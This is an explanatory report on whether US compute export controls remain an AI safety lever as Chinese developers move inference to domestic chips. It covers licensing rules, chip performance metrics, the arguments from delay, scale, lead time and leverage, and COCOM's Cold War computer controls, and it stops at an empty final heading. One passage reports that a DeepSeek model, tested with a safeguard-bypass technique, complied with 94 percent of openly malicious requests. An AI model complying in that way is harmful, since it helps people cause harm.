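# Whether compute export controls remain a safety lever once inference moves to domestic chips

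## What are compute export controls, and what do training and inference mean?

Compute export controls are government restrictions on selling, shipping or renting out the hardware that artificial intelligence (AI) developers depend on, above all the specialised chips in AI data centres. "Compute" means the computing power available for AI, which analysts measure by the number and performance of chips. The United States has applied the broadest controls since October 2022, chiefly against China, and Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of some chipmaking machines under their own laws. Some people defend the controls as a way to limit the dangers of advanced AI. Meanwhile, Chinese companies run more and more of their models on Chinese-designed chips, which foreign governments cannot withhold.

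### Licences, lists and foreign factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows it to list sensitive goods and require a licence to export them. To get a licence for a particular sale, the exporter describes the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS decides with other government agencies whether to permit it.

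The outcome of an export license application depends heavily on the review standard. Under a "presumption of denial," reviewers refuse an application unless the applicant shows good reason for an exception, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved one class of chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The leading example was the H200 from Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate the AI market. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

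An exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive goods, to see whether a sale needs a licence. Each entry has a code, a technical description and a set of destinations that require a licence. Advanced AI chips fall under code 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines by numerical performance thresholds. BIS also has jurisdiction over goods that are not on the list, many of which ship without a licence.

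The Entity List names organisations to which exporters may not send specified goods without a licence, even if other firms can buy the same goods without one. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reported in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* that BIS added 140 organisations to the list in December 2024, all of them involved in developing or producing advanced chips.

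American export law applies to more than goods leaving the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers everything located in the United States, American-origin items anywhere in the world, and foreign goods in which controlled American parts exceed a set share of the value, a quarter for most destinations. The foreign direct product rules also cover goods that may contain no American parts. Each of these rules sets two conditions. The item must come from specified American technology or software, either directly or because the plant that made it relies on essential equipment that comes from such technology or software. The item must also be going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers.

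A factory in Taiwan that makes a chip to a Chinese company's design needs an American licence to deliver it if the factory's production or testing machines derive from the specified American technology and BIS has marked the Chinese company on the Entity List for this purpose. This applies even if no American firm takes part and nothing crosses an American border. One version of the rule also covers chipmaking equipment that contains a chip from such a factory, when the equipment is bound for a marked buyer or for a Chinese plant that produces advanced chips. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so these rules give BIS some control over production abroad, but they do not let it block a Chinese factory that already has its machines from selling to a Chinese customer.

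### What is inside an AI chip

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. According to the research group Epoch AI, its two core parts are the processor (or logic die), which does the arithmetic, and the memory, which stores data and feeds it to the processor. Leading chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and placed right beside the processor. Both sit on a slab of silicon, where thousands of short copper wires between them carry far more data per second than an ordinary circuit board could. Manufacturers cannot make a single processor much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers now put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large processors to eight stacks of HBM.

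Most such chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. The core of AI work comes down to multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* Multiplying matrices takes a vast number of identical small steps, in each of which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. GPUs suit AI because they perform very many of these steps at once.

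The remaining part is the links between chips, which are needed because a large model does not fit on one chip. Chips within a group exchange data over fast connections such as Nvidia's NVLink, and groups exchange data over slower networks. If the memory or the links cannot keep up, the arithmetic units sit idle. A chip's rated speed is therefore a maximum, and how close a real workload comes to it depends on the rest of the system.

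### Training, inference and open weights

A current AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Training is the computation that produces or improves the weights. The developer runs examples through the model, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging their adjustments because they all work on the same weights.

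Inference means running the finished model to produce output, without changing its weights. The chips combine a user's input with the weights to compute an answer. A single request needs only enough chips to hold the model, and requests from different users can run independently. Inference starts with prefill, in which the chips read the input and arithmetic speed matters most. It then moves to decode, in which they write the output one word or word fragment at a time and memory bandwidth matters most.

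The line between training and inference is less clear in practice than in their definitions. Developers also run unfinished models in bulk to generate material that those models then learn from. The chips do the same kind of work as in inference, but the purpose is to improve the weights, so it is part of training.

Once training ends, the developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model, or publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. After publication, the developer no longer decides who runs the model, and whoever downloads it supplies the computing power for inference. In January 2025, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the weights of certain advanced models under export control, but only closed-weight ones. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed the control on weights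 in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### How regulators and analysts count compute

American chip rules rank chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Bit length is the number of bits used to store each number. Chips typically run twice as fast when the bit length halves, so multiplying by it stops a manufacturer from inflating the score by quoting the speed for shorter numbers.

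Nvidia's H100, for example, which began shipping in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same TPP. (Nvidia's data sheet lists speeds twice as high because it assumes the chip can skip half the entries in a matrix as zeros. The TPP formula does not count these skipped operations.) The H100's TPP is more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800.

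If the threshold were the only test, buyers could easily get round it by ordering a larger number of weaker chips. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added a second test, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now counts as a top-tier controlled chip if its performance density is high enough.

Analysts who want to add up different chips usually convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's TPP by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. For example, a thousand chips with a TPP of 8,000 each count as about five hundred H100s.

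Epoch AI cautions that this unit does not account for memory, for how many chips a fast link can join, or for the software that determines how much of the hardware a program can use. These omissions can matter more than what the unit counts. For example, Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has two versions of its Ascend 950. Both carry the same processor, made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, so each counts as half an H100. Epoch AI estimates that most of their memory is also Chinese-made. One version's memory moves 1.6 terabytes per second and the other's moves 4, so the second version could run up to two and a half times as fast on work limited by memory speed. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to fall short of their rating in practice because Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's.

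Ignoring memory also becomes a more serious problem over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 130-fold in a decade and memory about 8-fold. A newer chip can therefore have ten times the TPP of an older one but a much smaller advantage on memory-bound work. BIS seems to have recognised this, since its January 2026 rule for the H200 and similar chips caps memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

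H100-equivalents remain useful for comparing countries' chip stocks, because the gaps are often larger than the errors, but they are a weak guide to what a particular chip can do in inference.

### Three things that people call "controls"

Compute export controls restrict at least three different things, and Chinese chip production affects each of them differently, though people tend to discuss "the chip controls" as one measure in public debate.

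The best-known controls cover finished chips. A company needs a licence to ship an AI chip above the thresholds, or a computer that contains one, to China. The controls also depend on where the buyer is headquartered, so licence applications for sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country face a presumption of denial too. BIS extended the licence requirement to many third countries after reports that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips.

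Other controls cover the tools and parts for making chips. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting exports of advanced chipmaking machines as well as advanced chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the restrictions to more kinds of equipment and to certain high-bandwidth memory (HBM). These controls target China's capacity to make its own chips, so they affect Chinese-made chips more directly than the other controls do.

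The newest controls cover remote access. A Chinese company can rent time on a chip in a data centre abroad, so the chip never enters China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on this gap in 2023 and closed part of it on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, a small fraction of what training a frontier model takes. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipment.

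### National security first, AI safety by argument

The official purpose of the controls is national security. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the first chip rules by citing China's drive to modernise its armed forces and its policy of fusing military and civilian technology. A year later, the bureau said that AI models trained on advanced chips could help to design weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms, speed up military planning and support surveillance. The January 2026 rule refers to keeping America's technological superiority.

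The stated concern behind the controls is what a rival state could do with AI. This overlaps with AI safety on the danger that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. AI might also cause accidents, slip out of human control or arm private criminals, but these are separate worries that apply to American models as much as to Chinese ones. Others argue that chip controls also help with those dangers. Because the policy has a different aim, that claim needs its own evidence.

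That argument took shape when Chinese developers relied heavily on American chips for both training and inference. If they can now run their models on domestic chips, what can export controls still limit, and does limiting it make AI safer?

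## How could withholding chips make AI safer?

People who defend chip controls on safety grounds make four arguments, often several at once. A developer short of chips may train a dangerous model later (delay) or run fewer copies of it (scale limit). Developers in the lead may gain time for safety work (lead time). Governments that control the supply of chips may be able to trade access to them for safety commitments (leverage).

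All four depend on governments being able to control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons to think they can, drawing partly on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024). Compute is detectable because a large training run needs a great deal of hardware and electricity, excludable because a seller can refuse to ship chips, and quantifiable because analysts can count operations. Algorithms and published weights, by contrast, are very easy to copy.

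### Training a dangerous model later

Withholding chips could delay dangerous abilities. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and if a dangerous ability appears only above some amount of training compute, a developer without enough chips has to wait for it. Others can use that time to build defences and write rules.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system based on this idea, a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set number of operations. Their tools include export controls, production quotas, a global chip registry and chips that shut down at a fixed number of operations. They prefer a compute limit to safety tests as the trigger because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for, and because a limit applies before training begins.

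Their pause would bind American companies too, while the existing controls hold back only certain buyers. If an American company trains a dangerous model first, the controls delay only the second developer. That delay still helps if the second developer would have been more careless or would have published the weights.

A bigger difficulty is that training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, guessed in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost was falling about fourfold a year. If better methods alone account for that rate, a developer with only a sixteenth of the compute that a model takes today could train an equally capable one about two years from now (4 × 4 = 16) without more chips, as long as it learned the new methods. Getting more chips would shorten the wait. Al Ramiah and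 colleagues accept the problem and propose that experts lower the limit whenever a new model matches an older one with fewer operations.

### Running fewer copies

Running a trained model takes chips, so withholding chips limits how much AI work a government or company can do. At a given level of efficiency, half the chips produce half the output. This limit matters for harms that grow with the amount of AI work, but much less for harms that a single copy of a model could cause.

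In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei treats the number of AI copies as a source of power in itself. He fears AI-coordinated drone swarms and surveillance systems that read all the world's electronic communications, and he thinks only a "comparably smart and numerous" population of AIs could counter them. He also worries about undemocratic countries that host large data centres. This danger comes entirely from inference compute, because these countries could "run frontier AI at large scale" even though they cannot develop it, and their governments might seize the data centres.

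The same concern may explain why Amodei, in his January 2025 essay, wanted Washington to ban the H20, an Nvidia chip that was then still legal to sell to China. He described the chip as less efficient for training but more efficient for producing output, so banning it makes most sense if it matters how much AI China can run.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, puts the point in commercial and military terms. It says that developers need compute to serve users as well as to train models, and warns that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster and more widely. In these writings the scale limit is part of a larger argument about power between states. Using it as a safety argument requires assuming that the harm in question grows with the number of copies and that the buyer cannot find other chips to run them on.

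### Buying time for safety work

Amodei gives the fullest version of the lead-time argument. He thinks nobody can stop AI development, because authoritarian states would continue if democracies paused. He would instead slow those states "for a few years" by denying them chips and chipmaking machines. Democracies could then spend the extra time building powerful AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead.

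For this to work, the controls must open a gap wide enough that the leaders no longer fear being overtaken. The leaders must then all use that gap to proceed more cautiously, because any that did not would pull ahead of the rest. Amodei relies on industry standards and regulation to get them to act together.

Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese developers, and in May 2026 it estimated the actual lead at "at least several months". It argues that in a close race companies release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also says that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When an American government centre tested models using a common technique for getting round safeguards, one from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied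 with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The argument depends on a difference in caution, since a lead for the less careful side would not make anyone safer.

Cheaper training shortens the delay caused by withholding chips, but it doesn't necessarily shrink the lead. Amodei expects companies to spend as much as before and put any savings into smarter models, so the side with more chips stays ahead. This assumes that both sides learn the new methods at about the same speed.

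### Trading access for commitments

Access to chips can also be a reward for meeting safety standards. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees the export controls as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" and proposes formalising it as a Secure Chips Agreement. The agreement would be modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to states that fail to meet the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. An international AI agency would set the safeguards for AI, which could include risk assessments before large training runs and audits of data centres. Only countries that complied could import advanced chips in quantity.

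A supplier could keep the power to withhold computing after a chip is sold. Belfield describes a small processor on the chip that needs a digital certificate regularly renewed by the supplier. If the certificate isn't renewed, the chip slows down or stops.

Belfield gives two reasons why the threat of withholding chips would be effective. Buyers cannot stockpile advanced chips for long, because each generation soon goes out of date. Production is also unusually concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries, whereas each of the civilian goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The proposal assumes that this concentration will last, and in September 2024 Belfield thought Chinese self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". It also assumes that the parties can check one another's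 compliance, but Ansari finds that the hardware checks a treaty would need most are the least developed.

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and expects them to go best if the United States has the leverage of a large lead. In practice, this conflicts with Belfield's plan, which works only if Washington is prepared to sell the chips once a country complies. A government that wants to keep a large lead has a reason never to sell them.

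### Training compute or inference compute?

Delay depends on training compute, including the bulk runs of unfinished models that feed further training. The scale limit depends on inference compute alone.

Lead time depends mainly on training compute, because the lead is the gap between the best models on each side. Inference compute also matters once AI does part of the research, since the number of copies working on it would affect how soon the next model arrives. Anthropic expects frontier models to help build their successors.

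Leverage can come from a country's need for chips for either training or inference. Belfield describes the incentive as access to the chips needed for "frontier training runs and large-scale inference". A country that can make enough chips for only one of these still has something to bargain for, though less than before.

A Chinese company that moves its inference to Chinese-made chips therefore escapes the scale limit to the extent that those chips can do the work. The move seems to affect delay and lead time less, since training may still need foreign chips. But it can weaken them too, because a company that replaces Nvidia chips with Huawei chips for inference can use the Nvidia chips for training. The size of this effect depends on how many foreign chips the company was using for inference.

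### Do the controls sharpen the race?

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on risks could keep up. It also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei accepts that slowing AI would eventually require cooperation with China, yet wants to use restrictions to widen the American lead.

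Xiang's complaint points to a real difficulty. A government that believes its rival wants to hold it back has more reason to race, and to see any proposal for a joint slowdown as another attempt to do so. It also has more reason to build its own chip industry, which uses up the leverage that export controls provide.

Anthropic replies that a lead makes talks more productive. Belfield concedes that a Secure Chips Agreement could antagonise China further, but points out that, unlike the existing controls, it would give China a way to regain access to the chips. That reply holds only if Washington actually offers the agreement. Amodei argued in January 2026 that nobody could persuade authoritarian states to stop anyway, because no one could enforce such a promise. If he is right, the controls sacrifice little cooperation. But then it is hard to see how a slowdown that eventually needs China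 could work, unless the lead itself changes Beijing's mind.

The parties to this dispute have interests in it. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University whom Stan also cites, notes that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, and an article from Fudan University examines the commercial and political motives behind the company's policy positions. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of treating its views on China as beyond question. The commerce ministry wants the controls lifted. None of this refutes either argument. The two sides disagree about whether Beijing would have accepted limits on its own AI if the controls had never existed, which is difficult to test.

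### Would the leaders use the time for safety?

Amodei's two essays describe different uses for a lead in AI. In January 2025 he suggested that AI systems might help make smarter AI systems, so that a temporary lead could become a "durable advantage". A country that wanted this would develop AI as fast as it could. A year later he wanted to use the lead to be more cautious, but a country can't use the same month of lead for both.

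Anthropic's conduct gives some support to each reading. In November 2026 it was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to a group cited in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). At the end of that month, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed training its next flagship model until January, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* (2026). So a leading developer can choose to slow down, at least briefly, but Anthropic's American competitors were under no obligation to do the same.

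This is the weakest step in the argument from lead time. A chip shortage in China gives an American company no extra time against an American rival. Amodei's answer is to regulate all the companies, but he admits that American policymakers had largely rejected his proposals on both regulation and chips. Without such rules, export controls give the country as a whole room to be cautious, but each company still has the same reasons to hurry.

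### Can buyers get round a chip control?

The British think tank Chatham House argued in April 2026 that "any single point of control will be circumvented". Its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that chips are a lasting chokepoint. Smugglers reportedly move chips through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and more efficient inference. And the benefits of AI depend more and more on how widely a society uses it, which does not always require the largest models. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) goes further and suggests that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to work more efficiently.

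Defenders reply that export controls can work even if some chips get through. Amodei thinks that a company can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide ten billion, and he expects the most powerful models to need millions of chips. He thinks DeepSeek's success shows little about how developers would fare under a severe shortage, because the company reportedly had about 50,000 chips, perhaps a third to a half as many as the major American developers. Anthropic argues that better algorithms multiply what developers can do with compute but cannot replace it, and that finding them takes many experiments, which also need chips.

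This reply is stronger for delay and lead time than for the scale limit. If a frontier training run takes far more chips than smugglers can deliver, smuggled chips do not make it possible. Inference needs only the few chips that hold the model, so every further chip that gets through adds to the number of copies a buyer can run.

Chatham House would keep the chip controls and add compute thresholds for training, limits on who may query a model and how much, and identity checks on customers who use frontier systems through the cloud. Evading all of these is harder than evading one. But the query limits and identity checks work only where the company running the model or the data centre cooperates, so they would do little about a Chinese developer that runs its own model on Chinese-made chips in its own data centre.

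## What did COCOM's computer controls do to Soviet computing?

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to restrict sales of advanced computers and other goods to the Soviet Union, its European allies and China. The Soviet Union ended up far behind in computing, but its economy also had great trouble making and using computers, and people still disagree about how much of the gap the controls caused.

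### A gentlemen's agreement

COCOM had no treaty, and the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the members had ever written their understanding down. Seven countries began work in Paris in January 1950, and West Germany, Japan and six others had joined by 1953. At first the United States could pressure its allies because its aid to Western Europe was larger than Western Europe's trade with the East. In 1949 the aid was $6.3 billion and the trade was $1.8 billion, but by 1955 the trade was larger.

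COCOM's members kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and civilian goods with possible military uses. Computers, which COCOM began to control in 1958, were on the third list. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive civilian goods to communist countries without permission. They could sell some less sensitive goods in limited quantities, and others if they tracked the end use and reported the sale. Each government enforced the rules on its own companies under its own law.

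A company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer asked its government to seek a one-time exception. Delegates met weekly to decide on these requests, and a single objection blocked a request. A member could still go ahead by invoking its national interest, but governments did this only about 12 times in 30 years. More often they settled awkward cases privately or never submitted them.

The value of the computer requests COCOM approved rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977, when computers made up 63 percent of the total. COCOM refused 12 of the 1,380 requests it considered in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. It also filed about half of all requests, because American firms led the world in computers and were often the only supplier.

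Such a low refusal rate suggests that by the 1970s COCOM was mostly slowing and screening sales. Its approval added an average of 40 days to most American export cases. The embargo may still have prevented other sales, since companies had little reason to apply when they expected a refusal.

### Copying IBM

According to *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a history thesis on export controls and Soviet technology policy, Soviet computer scientists were serious competitors to the West in the late 1950s. But Soviet industry struggled to produce their designs in quantity. In 1967 the United States began to allow licences for simple computer production lines in Eastern Europe. Within months the Soviet Council of Ministers decided to import and copy foreign machines, and moved resources away from domestic designs.

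The main result was the Ryad series, also known as ES, which the Soviet Union built with its allies. The first generation imitated IBM's System/360 family of mainframes (large general-purpose computers), and the next imitated its successor, the System/370. According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), imitating a proven design saved most of the cost of research and let the machines run software that IBM had already written. Soviet engineers also copied smaller computers from the American company Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and some of the copies ran DEC's programs unchanged.

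Copying caused a delay because the engineers could start only once the original was on sale. Ryad machines reached their first users seven to eight years after the IBM models they imitated. The CIA thought the real gap was about four years longer once it accounted for quantity, quality and value for money.

Owning a chip was also very different from being able to manufacture it. The CIA estimated that a Soviet team needed one to four years to reverse-engineer an American microprocessor, whereas a novice could copy a stolen program at once. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Low output hurt quality as well as supply, because American manufacturers learned to fix their production processes largely by making chips in huge numbers.

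Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the Soviet radio industry, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one".

### Smuggled machines

The Soviet state also stole and smuggled what it could not buy. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to collect Western technology, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents worked on this worldwide, according to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence operations had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

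DEC's VAX computers were a favourite target. Richard Mueller, a West German businessman, helped the Soviet Union obtain modern electronics for more than a decade. The American government put him on a list of forbidden customers in 1981, but Time reported that by 1983 he had still bought two VAX 11-780s and other equipment by ordering from DEC's West German subsidiary through a company he controlled. In November 1983 Swedish police and customs officers were watching four crates in the port of Helsingborg that they thought contained sensitive American computing equipment. DEC had apparently delivered the cargo to South Africa, according to *Computer probe* (1983), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press.

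These routes stayed open for years. In December 1988, American customs officers arrested a man in Miami who had allegedly tried to ship a $1.1 million VAX 8800 to Bulgaria, according to the Los Angeles Times (*The Nation*, 1988).

COCOM's members were poorly placed to stop this traffic. Only the United States controlled what happened to its goods after the first sale abroad, and Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says that governments usually overlooked violations. The major exception came after the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which helped its shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. The United States sanctioned both companies.

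### Making do with weak chips

Soviet designers tried to get more speed from slow components by running many of them at once. Their projects covered almost as wide a range of parallel designs as Western ones, but in less depth, according to *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin et al., 1994), a paper that American and Russian specialists prepared for a joint meeting of their academies of sciences in December 1992. Users also put great effort into algorithms, mathematical models and system software to make up for poor hardware. The Russian authors thought this had worked very well for high-priority tasks, but Western specialists had little published work from which to judge.

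The Elbrus-1, a large Soviet scientific computer from the 1970s, could in principle combine up to ten processors. Of the machines in use that a CIA source knew about, only one had two processors, and the rest had one. The CIA suspected that Soviet programmers had not managed to write an operating system that could coordinate more. Western engineers also thought that slow Soviet disk drives would severely hamper any computer that ran faster than about 5 million operations per second, however many processors it had.

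Redundancy helped the Soviets compensate for unreliable computers in their long-range missiles, which carried three copies of each onboard computer, while the American Minuteman and MX missiles carried one. Individual Soviet computers failed in flight tests, but the CIA knew of no test that failed because the set as a whole did. Such workarounds suited a small number of important, well-defined jobs but did much less for a factory or university that needed a reliable general-purpose computer.

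### Sales under supervision

COCOM's members could also approve a computer sale with conditions attached. During détente, the easing of Cold War tensions in the late 1960s and 1970s, the American government developed what the historian Mario Daniels calls a "special, unusually elaborate international regime" for computer exports to the Soviet Union. It was meant to let a buyer have a powerful machine for civilian work while limiting and checking how they used it.

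American companies found the government's decisions hard to predict. The chief executive of Control Data Corporation, a leading supercomputer maker, complained that the Defense Department's "inconsistent" reviews were creating an "adversarial" relationship with industry, according to Phenomenal World (2021). In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision the following April, but a French firm got the contract.

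By 1992 the American rules for the most powerful computers, called the Supercomputer Safeguards Plan, required operators to keep citizens of restricted countries away from the machine, control passwords strictly, run only approved programs and keep the computer off all networks. Staff also had to inspect usage logs every day and record how each program used the processor.

Goodman and colleagues thought these measures did control access, but they pointed out that a monitoring log shows only who ran a program, for how long and with what resources, not what problem it was solving. Supervisors had long found it hard to tell permitted work from forbidden work while it was running.

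One proposal was to relax the rules in steps. Russian scientists would first learn to program a particular Western parallel computer, then write their software in Russia and test it on the Western machine. If that went well, a small version of the machine would go to Russia under joint supervision. The suppliers would then add processors, memory or software for each year without a violation.

This is an early version of the bargain Belfield proposes for AI chips, in which countries that accept safeguards get access to hardware. The buyer complies to get the next upgrade, so the arrangement loses its force if the buyer can get comparable hardware at home, which Russia could not do in 1992.

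### Where Soviet computing stood in 1992

Goodman and colleagues reported that Russian industry could not reliably mass-produce chips with features smaller than 1.5 microns, which limited each chip to about 30,000 transistors. American manufacturers were putting well over a million on a chip. Russian factories had not made a single-chip processor as dense as Intel's 386, from 1985.

The gap was just as clear in finished computers. The Elbrus-2, in series production from 1985, used up to ten processors to reach 125 million instructions per second. By 1992 a single mass-produced American microprocessor could execute between 50 and 200 million. Instruction counts are only a rough way to compare different designs, but by that measure one cheap chip about matched a machine that had been among the best in the Soviet Union. Two intended successors to the Elbrus-2 were still prototypes or close to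 it, and government orders were dwindling as the Russian economy collapsed.

### How much of the lag did the controls cause?

Marks, in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, gives the controls the most credit. He thinks it is only a slight exaggeration to say that the controls and the NATO alliance together played the key role in the West's victory. Part of his evidence is that Russia looked backward to visitors after 1989, but it would have looked backward even if its own economic system had been entirely to blame.

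More careful judgements also point to some effect. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was assessing his own programme, and he did not attribute the whole lead to the restrictions.

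*Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, an article published by the American Foreign Service Association, treats Moscow's hard lobbying against the controls as perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that they worked. The lobbying shows that Soviet leaders thought the controls were hurting them, but it can't show how much damage the controls did.

Leaks in the controls provide better evidence. A Soviet defector gave the West the Farewell documents, which came from inside Directorate T. The Defense Department used them to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in the mid-1980s. If illicit imports helped that much, a tighter embargo would have kept the Soviet Union further behind. The same figures also mean that the embargo, with all its gaps, did not prevent a rapid catch-up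 in the field it targeted most heavily.

In 1985 the CIA listed nine reasons why Soviet computing lagged, all of them domestic. They included rigid central planning, secrecy that left engineers ignorant of one another's work, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, and managers with nothing to gain from trying new technology. Soviet officials also worried that computers might help opponents of the regime. But the CIA thought that complete factories or detailed production know-how from abroad could narrow a particular gap "at least temporarily".

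In one case the Soviet Union did get a complete factory. A Japanese firm built a plant in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, to make plated-wire memory, a magnetic type that resists radiation and keeps its contents without power. The plant, handed over in December 1976, could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of capacity. The CIA's report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals and finds no fault with the Japanese equipment. The Japanese firm stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it delivered the factory.

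Galeev and Sastry describe Soviet ministries, intelligence departments and factories outbidding one another for the same smuggled Western products. A truck plant, military factories, the state tourism agency Intourist and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer. Each purchase used money and smuggling capacity that a better-organised buyer would have spent on the most important user.

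Cappiello thinks Western and Soviet policies together widened the gap. On her account, loosening the controls did some of the damage, because it tempted Soviet planners to give up their own computer research when they could buy Western designs. After that, Soviet progress depended on what the West invented and was willing to sell. It is therefore hard to say how much of the lag each side caused, because the controls shaped Soviet decisions that did harm the controls alone would not have done.

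Lind and Mastanduno conclude that controls likely mattered but that Soviet economic inefficiency was perhaps the most important factor. The evidence supports them, since Soviet organisations regularly failed to spread or reproduce Western equipment even when they obtained it. A stricter embargo would have left them worse off, but the Soviet Union would probably not have become a computing power even if more equipment had leaked through.

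The shortage was also uneven. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for important military and civilian projects that needed only a few. Ordinary industry and the Eastern European allies went short. The CIA was also reasonably confident that the lag had delayed, weakened or ruled out some military systems that needed extremely fast computers, most likely missile defence.

### How China differs

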